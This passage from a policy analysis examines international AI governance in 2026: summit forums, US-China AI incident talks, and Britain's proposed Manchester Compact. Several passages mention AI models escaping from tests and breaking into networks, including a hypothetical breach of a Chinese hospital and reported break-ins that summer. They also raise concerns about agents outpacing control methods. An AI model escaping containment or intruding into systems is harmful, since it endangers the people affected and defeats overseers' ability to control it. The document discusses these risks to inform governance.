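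Robert Keohane and David Victor were more optimistic about fragmentation in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), arguing that a loose set of institutions can be more flexible than one comprehensive system and can adapt better when conditions change.

#### The cost of attending everything

Later events support the argument about cost. In July 2026 a small delegation in Geneva had to choose between the Global Dialogue and the information society forum, which met on the same days. Holding both meetings in one city saved on flights, but a meeting in Shanghai a week later required another long trip.

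Campaigners face the same problem. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports on an online workshop that the initiative held in May with Swiss officials and an Indian university centre. More than 65 people from five regions took part, and the Latin American group complained of "summit proliferation". Participants said that organisations with direct experience of AI's effects often cannot pay for travel to Geneva, and that governments refuse some of their visa applications.

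Repeated reporting causes a different kind of waste. A developer such as OpenAI has to describe its risk management for California and the EU, has promised to do so under the Seoul commitments, and has now promised a report to the OECD. Large companies can manage this, but they tend to reuse existing documents. Bogen and colleagues found that a third of the Hiroshima reports relied heavily on links to other documents, and that some companies gave links instead of answers. The public may therefore learn little new from another report by a large developer. Smaller companies have fewer documents to reuse and fewer staff to write new ones.

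#### Speed

The UN's experience supports the worry that a universal body would be slow. In September 2024, governments agreed to hold the Global Dialogue, which first met 22 months later. Britain announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023 and held it five months later. Some specialists at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise found the UN's debate too abstract. Others saw it as the first real opportunity for poorer countries to influence AI governance.

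Speed did not make the summits' work last, however, and the risk thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul never appeared.

#### Forum shopping

Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever international body is most likely to give the answer one wants. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement, then held its own Pax Silica summit in June 2026, where it joined 34 other countries in a statement favouring a "pro-growth" approach to AI. China proposed its organisation in July 2025, after the United States and its partners had set up a testing network without China.

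Negotiating in another forum is sometimes useful. In the 1990s, countries that wanted to ban landmines could not do so through UN arms talks, where every participant had to agree. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they signed a treaty in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out. A coalition without the United States and China can do even less about frontier AI, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries.

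The most harmful result of forum shopping would be conflicting standards, where a model built to pass one bloc's tests would fail the other's. The specialists who met in July 2026 thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. So far, though, the new forums have mostly produced statements, which conflict less than technical rules do.

The two new groups may also prove weaker than they look. The same specialists noted that the Chinese organisation had no Western signatories and few African ones, and some thought it was mostly for show. Several questioned what Pax Silica could offer without a public plan. They said many of its members want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

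Centralisation can also be difficult in practice, as China's organisation shows. If only some countries join a central body, it becomes one more forum for the others to deal with.

#### When overlap is useful

Since 2020, some forums have divided up the work without a central authority. The International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope when the UN planned its own scientific panel, and the OECD designed the Hiroshima questions to fit with other risk management systems. These are signs of the self-organisation that Cihon, Maas and Kemp recommended looking for, but they come from bodies whose members were already on good terms.

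Overlap is also useful because one forum can take up a topic that another drops. The New Delhi declaration left safety out, but five months later the UN's Global Dialogue devoted one of its four main sessions to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the UN's scientific panel drew attention to agents that were improving faster than methods for controlling them. If the summits had been the only international forum for AI, governments would have had nowhere to discuss safety together that year. The summits may soon have to serve as the backup themselves, because the Global Dialogue is authorised to meet only once more.

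### Proposals for a distinct role

Before the Paris summit, AI governance researchers were worried that the series was losing its purpose. Velasco pointed out in *The AI Summit Series* that senior officials and executives could not attend every AI event and would skip any without a clear purpose. She wanted the summits to include companies and civil society, focus on the most advanced AI, and work closely with the AI safety institutes. A three-to-five-year plan would keep each host from starting over.

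The first feature has become less distinctive. Velasco argued that the Seoul commitments could not have come from a forum centred on governments, such as the G7. Companies now report under a G7 code, and their leaders have had lunch with G7 presidents and prime ministers, but the companies haven't promised the G7 that they will stop developing a model that is too dangerous. No other forum has taken over the focus on advanced AI either. Even the Hiroshima process, which began with advanced systems, now invites reports from almost anyone who builds or uses AI.

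The third feature creates a dilemma because the safety institutes have the technical knowledge that summit delegates lack, but neither China nor India belongs to their network. In a longer paper, Velasco and 29 others warned that relying heavily on the network could make China feel excluded and discourage it from taking part. A summit could avoid this by using the network's published methods without giving network members a special role in negotiations.

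#### A more formal structure

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) came from a research group at Oxford, and several of its authors work at Chinese institutions. It proposes splitting the summits into two tracks. In the first, a small group of leading countries would negotiate about advanced AI, with the main developers present. In the second, a wider group would discuss how AI could serve the public.

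Countries in the first track would bid to host, and they would choose the winner two years ahead. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, an arrangement diplomats call a troika. A small permanent team would support them and keep records from one summit to the next. Leaders would meet every year, and ministers and technical experts would meet in between to check progress on earlier promises.

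Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that more structure could reduce flexibility. A government may be less willing to pay for a summit if others have already set the agenda. India, for example, might not have wanted to host a meeting mainly about frontier risks, and without India the series might have attracted far fewer developing countries. They therefore propose leaving the second track to the host and giving it the final say over what its summit produces. They also warn that countries' willingness to take part matters more than any particular design.

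The objection about exclusion is harder to answer. The paper suggests 16 possible members for the first track: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the 16 are the EU or its member states, and none is in Africa or Latin America, although Kenya belongs to the testing network. Poorer countries would be left to discuss the benefits of AI while richer ones negotiated about its dangers, even though those dangers could affect everyone.

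The first track could probably include a dozen more countries without becoming unworkable. Small groups sometimes agree on more, but the larger group at Bletchley still agreed on strong language about severe risk. Dennis and colleagues suggested another way to share influence, which is to have a leading AI country and one without frontier developers co-host each summit.

### Do the Geneva plans follow this advice?

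Switzerland is not on the list of 16 either, so it could not have bid for the 2027 summit under the Oxford proposal. Its plans still match some of the advice in both papers.

| Proposal | Plans for Geneva 2027 |
|---|---|
| Include companies and civil society | Yes; both can join preparatory events |
| Concentrate on advanced AI | No; the themes are prosperity and trustworthy use |
| Work closely with safety institutes | Not among the announced plans |
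| Choose hosts two years ahead | Geneva had 16 months' notice; the United Arab Emirates has about two years |
| Plan with the previous and next hosts | Partly |
| Keep a small permanent team | No, though Swiss officials are considering how to give the series more continuity |
| Meet every year, with ministers meeting in between | No; there is a 16-month gap, with open consultations instead of ministerial meetings |
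| Work with the UN | Yes, at least on timing |

Cooperation between hosts is the closest the summits have come to a troika. Switzerland worked closely with India in preparing its offer to host, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), and it plans to work with the United Arab Emirates, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*. The governments cooperate voluntarily, so a later host could stop.

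Swiss officials told the workshop in May that they did not want to duplicate the UN's Global Dialogue or AI for Good. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, lists the summit as taking place alongside AI for Good in 2027. Holding them together would save some delegations a second trip, but the public may find it harder to tell them apart. The next Global Dialogue will be in New York a month before the summit.

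The focus of the Geneva summit has also shifted. In February 2026 the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said it would focus on international law and on building common rules that countries could accept, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. In July the responsible minister, Albert Rösti, said international governance of AI was good if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). The government's plan, published in August, does not mention international law.

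*Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), by the Swiss organisations GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace, summarises 52 written responses and a discussion among invited experts. Contributors were frustrated with summits that end in principles nobody puts into practice. They wanted a few usable products, such as audit templates, guides for small businesses and AI literacy courses. The contributors were not a representative sample, and many of their ideas would duplicate existing work. The OECD, for example, already runs a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and has connected it to the Hiroshima reports.

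A public register of summit commitments would add more. Participants in the May workshop suggested one that named who was responsible for each commitment and set a deadline, with a review halfway between summits. Dennis and colleagues had already proposed that the summits become the main place for tracking the Seoul commitments. The OECD cannot track Chinese companies' commitments under its present rules, and the Global Dialogue does not collect company reports. A few Swiss officials could set up the register before June 2027, but without a permanent team it would last only if the United Arab Emirates agreed to take it over.

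## What can a summit achieve when the United States and China disagree about global rules?

A summit can still get American and Chinese signatures on general principles and prepare definitions and test methods for governments to use later. It cannot do much to limit frontier developers while the US government opposes global regulation, because most leading developers are American. Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss AI accidents directly, but their September 2026 agreement came out of trade talks, and the AI summits probably had little to do with it.

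### What each side wants

#### The United States

Vice President JD Vance set out the Trump administration's view at the Paris summit in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. But he also asked for international rules that would help AI develop instead of strangling it.

A year later in New Delhi, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, went further. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, objecting to bureaucracies and centralised control. He encouraged other countries to build on American technology instead.

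The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration even though the Trump administration objects to international control over AI. The two positions are largely compatible because the declaration creates no rules and no new authority.

President Trump repeated the objection on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, at the leaders' meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of 21 economies. He called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management. News agencies disagree about one important word in the speech. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation", while the Turkish agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust".

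If Trump said "robust", he was rejecting strong domestic laws as well as international ones. "Globalist" would leave more room for an American law, and it fits better with Kratsios's speech and with Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Either way, it would be hard to persuade him to accept a global regulator.

#### China

The Chinese government says it wants global rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published two weeks before the Bletchley summit, called for AI to remain under human control and supported talks at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. It also opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, an obvious complaint about American chip controls.

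Chinese officials have maintained this position. At a G20 meeting in September 2026, Vice Commerce Minister Jiang Chenghua supported the UN as the main channel for setting AI standards, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). In Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping asked the United States to work with China on AI's security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But his message to the wider APEC meeting was mostly about growth. He called AI an engine of innovation and urged governments to use it to upgrade their industries.

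China's interest in the summit series is harder to judge. It sent a vice premier to Paris but only a small delegation to New Delhi. That summit took place in the week of Lunar New Year, and China's relations with India are often tense, so the delegation's size is weak evidence that Beijing has lost interest. Still, China now has its own AI organisation in Shanghai and a UN dialogue to attend, so it needs the summits less than it did in 2023.

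Global rules could also help China by slowing the United States, which has far more computing power. Xi's concern about control may be sincere, but other governments cannot tell from his speeches. A Chinese law requiring developers to keep frontier models under control, including models they use only internally, would be more convincing, but China's binding rules mostly concern content.

#### The European Union

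The EU already has its own AI rules and supports international ones. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, speaking in Paris on the same day as Vance, defended the AI Act as a single set of safe rules for 450 million people, though she also promised to cut red tape. The EU has endorsed every main summit text and signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in 2024.

The EU has a practical reason to want other countries to adopt duties similar to its own, since developers would then have less incentive to launch elsewhere first. But the EU has few frontier developers, so its influence depends mostly on access to its market. That gives it less to offer in negotiations over models that American or Chinese companies test and use internally.

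### Can the United States and China deal with AI risks directly?

Trump and Xi agreed to regular talks on AI during Xi's visit to Washington in late September 2026. The White House said that a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" would discuss risks and benefits and that its next meeting would take place by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", a term researchers usually reserve for systems far more capable than people.

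The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, and both confirmed the agreement, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They promised to speed up separate work on crisis communication between their armed forces. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

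In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These subjects are close to the Bletchley summit's original agenda. But when Trump agreed to the channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

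#### Did the November meeting happen?

The talks were still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two days later in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi set out their different views on regulation. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a result from the dialogue or said the channel was working. It is unclear whether officials held the promised meeting.

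The governments had also not said which incidents would require a warning, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

Suppose an American AI model escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. Without a warning, Chinese officials might think the US government had attacked it. A quick message could explain that the break-in was an accident and help the hospital contain it. But officials in Washington could send that message only if they knew about the accident. No federal law requires the developer to tell them, and a report to California might arrive days later. They would also have to admit the mistake to a rival government, and Chinese officials would have to believe them.

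Such problems were common with earlier hotlines, and governments can sometimes fix them. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but they did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation. The AI channel could develop in the same way, but it would be useless if one side refused to answer. China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon.

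#### Did the summits help to bring the talks about?

The best evidence that summits have helped comes from 2023. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, and two weeks later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. The declaration's shared description of severe risk may have made the subject easier to raise, but diplomats had started preparing for the Biden-Xi meeting well before Bletchley.

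Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. They produced no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office. In November 2024, at a bilateral meeting in Peru rather than an AI summit, Biden and Xi did agree that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The 2026 agreement has even less connection to the summits. On the weekend before Xi's visit, Bessent discussed AI with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at talks that also covered trade and helped prepare for the visit, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China's state news agency also described the AI discussion as part of economic and trade consultations, in a story China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The break-ins by AI models that summer had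 given both governments a more urgent reason to talk than any summit declaration had.

The summits may have helped indirectly, by giving officials a common vocabulary and by supporting a scientific report that Chinese experts contributed to. But Chinese and Western scientists had also been meeting outside the summits, in unofficial dialogues that began in October 2023. The two governments would probably have made the 2026 agreement without the summits.

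### Three ways to reach an agreement

Governments that want more than the present arrangements have three main options. They can seek a text that every major power will sign, form a coalition of willing countries, or wait for the United States and China to make a deal that others can join.

| Format | Reach over frontier developers | Likely content | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All major powers** | Nearly all developers, through their home governments | General principles such as human control; voluntary steps | Governments sign and change nothing, or one power refuses to sign |
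| **Coalition of the willing** | Few developers at home; others only if they want to sell there | Common incident definitions, shared tests, possibly matching laws | Developers delay their launches, or the United States retaliates |
| **US-China deal that others join** | Most leading developers | Accident warnings, testing practices, limits on a few extreme uses | Relations break down, or other countries reject terms they did not help to write |

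#### All major powers

An agreement that includes everyone can still have substance. The Bletchley summit produced strong language on catastrophic risk because neither the United States nor China objected to it. As late as 2024, the two countries supported each other's AI resolutions in the UN General Assembly. Much of the present disagreement therefore comes from the change of administration in Washington, and another change could reduce it.

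For now, a joint summit declaration can be only as demanding as its most reluctant signatory allows. The organisers can keep stronger language by going ahead without a major power, as France did in Paris when the United States refused to sign, but the agreement then loses most of its reach. If everyone signs a weak text, ministers may treat the signatures as an achievement in themselves and put off harder decisions.

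#### A coalition of the willing

Countries that already want stricter rules, such as the signatories of the Finnish-led declaration on human control, could agree on more detailed ones. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) observes that middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate and argues that Britain should help them.

Such a coalition would have little direct authority over developers, most of which are in the United States or China, but it would have more influence as a group of customers. Many American developers have already signed the EU's Code of Practice. If Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea accepted the same Model Report that developers write for the AI Office, a developer could satisfy five regulators with one document, and would lose more sales by refusing to provide it. This could work even without the US government's consent,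 as long as the companies wanted access to those markets.

Market access would not solve every problem. A company could keep a dangerous model for internal use, or launch it late in the coalition's countries. The US government could also treat the rules as a trade barrier and threaten tariffs. Some members could respond by threatening to withhold technology, such as the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. But a coalition would be unlikely to use that threat against the United States, because many of its members depend on American models and military protection.

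#### A US-China deal that others join

Rival powers have sometimes drafted rules for the rest of the world. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Other governments negotiated changes, and the treaty opened for signature less than a year later. Almost every country eventually joined, although France and China joined only in 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never have.

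Countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty were promised benefits in return, including help with civilian nuclear technology. An AI deal would probably need a similar offer, such as early warnings about dangerous models or access to tools for testing them. Without one, smaller countries would take on duties that mainly protected the United States and China.

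A deal between the United States and China would have the best chance of affecting what the leading developers do. But summits have the least influence over this option, because such a deal depends on relations between two leaders who disagree about trade, chips and Taiwan. It can also be fragile. In climate policy, a joint American and Chinese announcement in 2014 helped make the Paris agreement possible a year later, but the United States has since left that agreement twice.

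A coalition, the US-China channel and a summit can complement each other. A coalition could draft a precise definition of a serious AI incident, and the United States and China could adopt it for their channel, which still has no such definition. A summit of all major powers could then invite other countries to use it too. The summit would add little new text, but it would stop the channel from becoming a private arrangement that leaves others affected by an incident uninformed.

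### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

The British government is trying to get all the major powers to accept a global AI agreement. According to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September 2026 that nations should "rise to this moment", and he presented Britain as an honest broker. He wants the G20 to adopt the agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, during Britain's presidency in 2027.

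Prime Minister Burnham is worried about AI that can improve itself with little or no human direction. On 30 November he proposed four guardrails, which his office published in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Each has some support in Washington and Beijing, but also faces at least one serious obstacle.

| Guardrail | Common ground | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Bessent wants human judgment in command; Xi wants AI under human control | Governments have no agreed test of whether people are in control |
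| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | The United States and China have agreed to warn each other | US federal law requires no such reports, and neither power has promised to warn other countries |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Some developers already work with outside evaluators | China is unlikely to admit foreign inspectors, and the United States opposes new oversight bodies |
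| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Every G20 government can support this in general terms | Governments disagree about who the bad actors are |

The guardrail on human control is the easiest to agree on, but also the easiest to make meaningless. A developer could claim to be in control because an engineer can switch a model off, even if nobody would notice in time that this was necessary. The government's wording is better than a bare reference to human control because it covers people's ability to detect a problem as well as to intervene. Negotiators would still have to decide how quickly people must notice a problem and what evidence would show that they can.

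The guardrail on incident reporting could be the most useful, since governments can tell whether a report has arrived. Without a new regulator, each G20 member could name an office to receive warnings, use the same definition of a serious incident and promise to tell any country whose people or systems were affected.

#### What the G20 has already accepted

Britain will have to build on a text that the United States shaped. The US government hosted the G20's innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. According to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026), a White House official said as the meeting opened that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

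The ministers agreed on a joint statement, which the American hosts summarised in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said getting everyone to agree had taken "an enormous amount of work", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

In the official text, the G20 ministers call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". They want new regulation to cover only problems that existing rules cannot address, and expect consumers to decide which AI models best meet their needs. They do not mention frontier models, human control or a duty on developers to report incidents. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), a second text from the same meeting, repeats the call for sovereignty.

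Sovereignty is a Chinese demand as well as an American one. China's 2023 initiative asked countries to respect each other's sovereignty when they supply AI. The EU can use the sentence on sovereignty to defend the AI Act against American complaints. China has been willing to refuse G20 texts that it strongly dislikes. At about the same time, it accepted only part of a finance ministers' statement because it objected to language on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). Its agreement in Chapel Hill therefore suggests that it can work with the language on sovereignty, even though Jiang used the same meeting to call for a global system of governance.

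The statement therefore makes a G20 regulator very unlikely, but it still allows a compact that each country carries out through its own laws. Its sentence on sovereignty allows for "engagement in international discussions". The ministers also encouraged members to "advance measurement science for AI" and thought that AI could help countries avoid repeating each other's product tests. Britain could present shared methods for testing frontier models as part of the work on measurement.

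The G20's AI Principles, which leaders welcomed in 2019 during Trump's first term, may also help. The ministers acknowledged these principles. Under them, developers and users of AI should have safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination", so Britain could describe human control as something the G20 had already accepted. However, the principles predate by years much government worry about models escaping from tests.

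#### Can Britain get both signatures?

The G20 normally works by consensus, so any member can block a text, but a determined host can sometimes go ahead anyway. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, and most of the other members adopted a declaration without it. Britain could also proceed without the United States when it hosts in 2027, but a compact on frontier AI would then leave out most of the companies it was meant to influence.

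American agreement is possible. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, reported that the administration wanted other countries to follow its lead on AI while its own officials disagreed about strategy. Bessent's interest in testing and accident warnings overlaps with two of Burnham's guardrails. An American official could accept those two as cooperation between sovereign states and still reject "global governance". The US government might also prefer a weak compact to one that other countries wrote without it.

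Burnham also has to reassure China. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that his visit to the UN also brought news of a British-American partnership on AI for defence. Chinese officials may find it hard to see Britain as a neutral broker while it develops military AI with their main rival. But a compact about human control would support a principle that Xi himself has endorsed, and he might not want to be the leader who blocked it.

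Alex Krasodomski thinks Britain can use its presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but only if the United States and China take part (Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*). Chatham House, which published his argument, has also made a case for coordination among middle powers, which is a less demanding goal. The two arguments are compatible if a smaller group prepares the technical work and the major powers later agree to use it.

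Politico was more doubtful, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), from the Greek news site Enikos. It pointed to American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. Britain has about a year to settle questions that governments have discussed since Bletchley, including how much risk is acceptable.

A deeper objection is that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, as Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warned. The break-ins of 2026 partly support this view. They were serious enough to start investigations and encourage bilateral talks, but not to change the American position on global rules.

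Nuclear safety is a more hopeful example of the same argument. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union did not immediately tell its neighbours. Within five months, governments had adopted a treaty requiring countries to warn of nuclear accidents that could affect others. They moved this quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published non-binding guidelines on the subject the year before, though these had attracted little attention until the accident.

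Britain could prepare similar material for AI even if the compact fails. Burnham has asked the AI Security Institute to publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December 2026, and he has offered its expertise to other countries. The institute can write a standard or advise another government without American or Chinese consent, but it still depends on AI developers for access to the newest models, which it needs to know whether the standard works.
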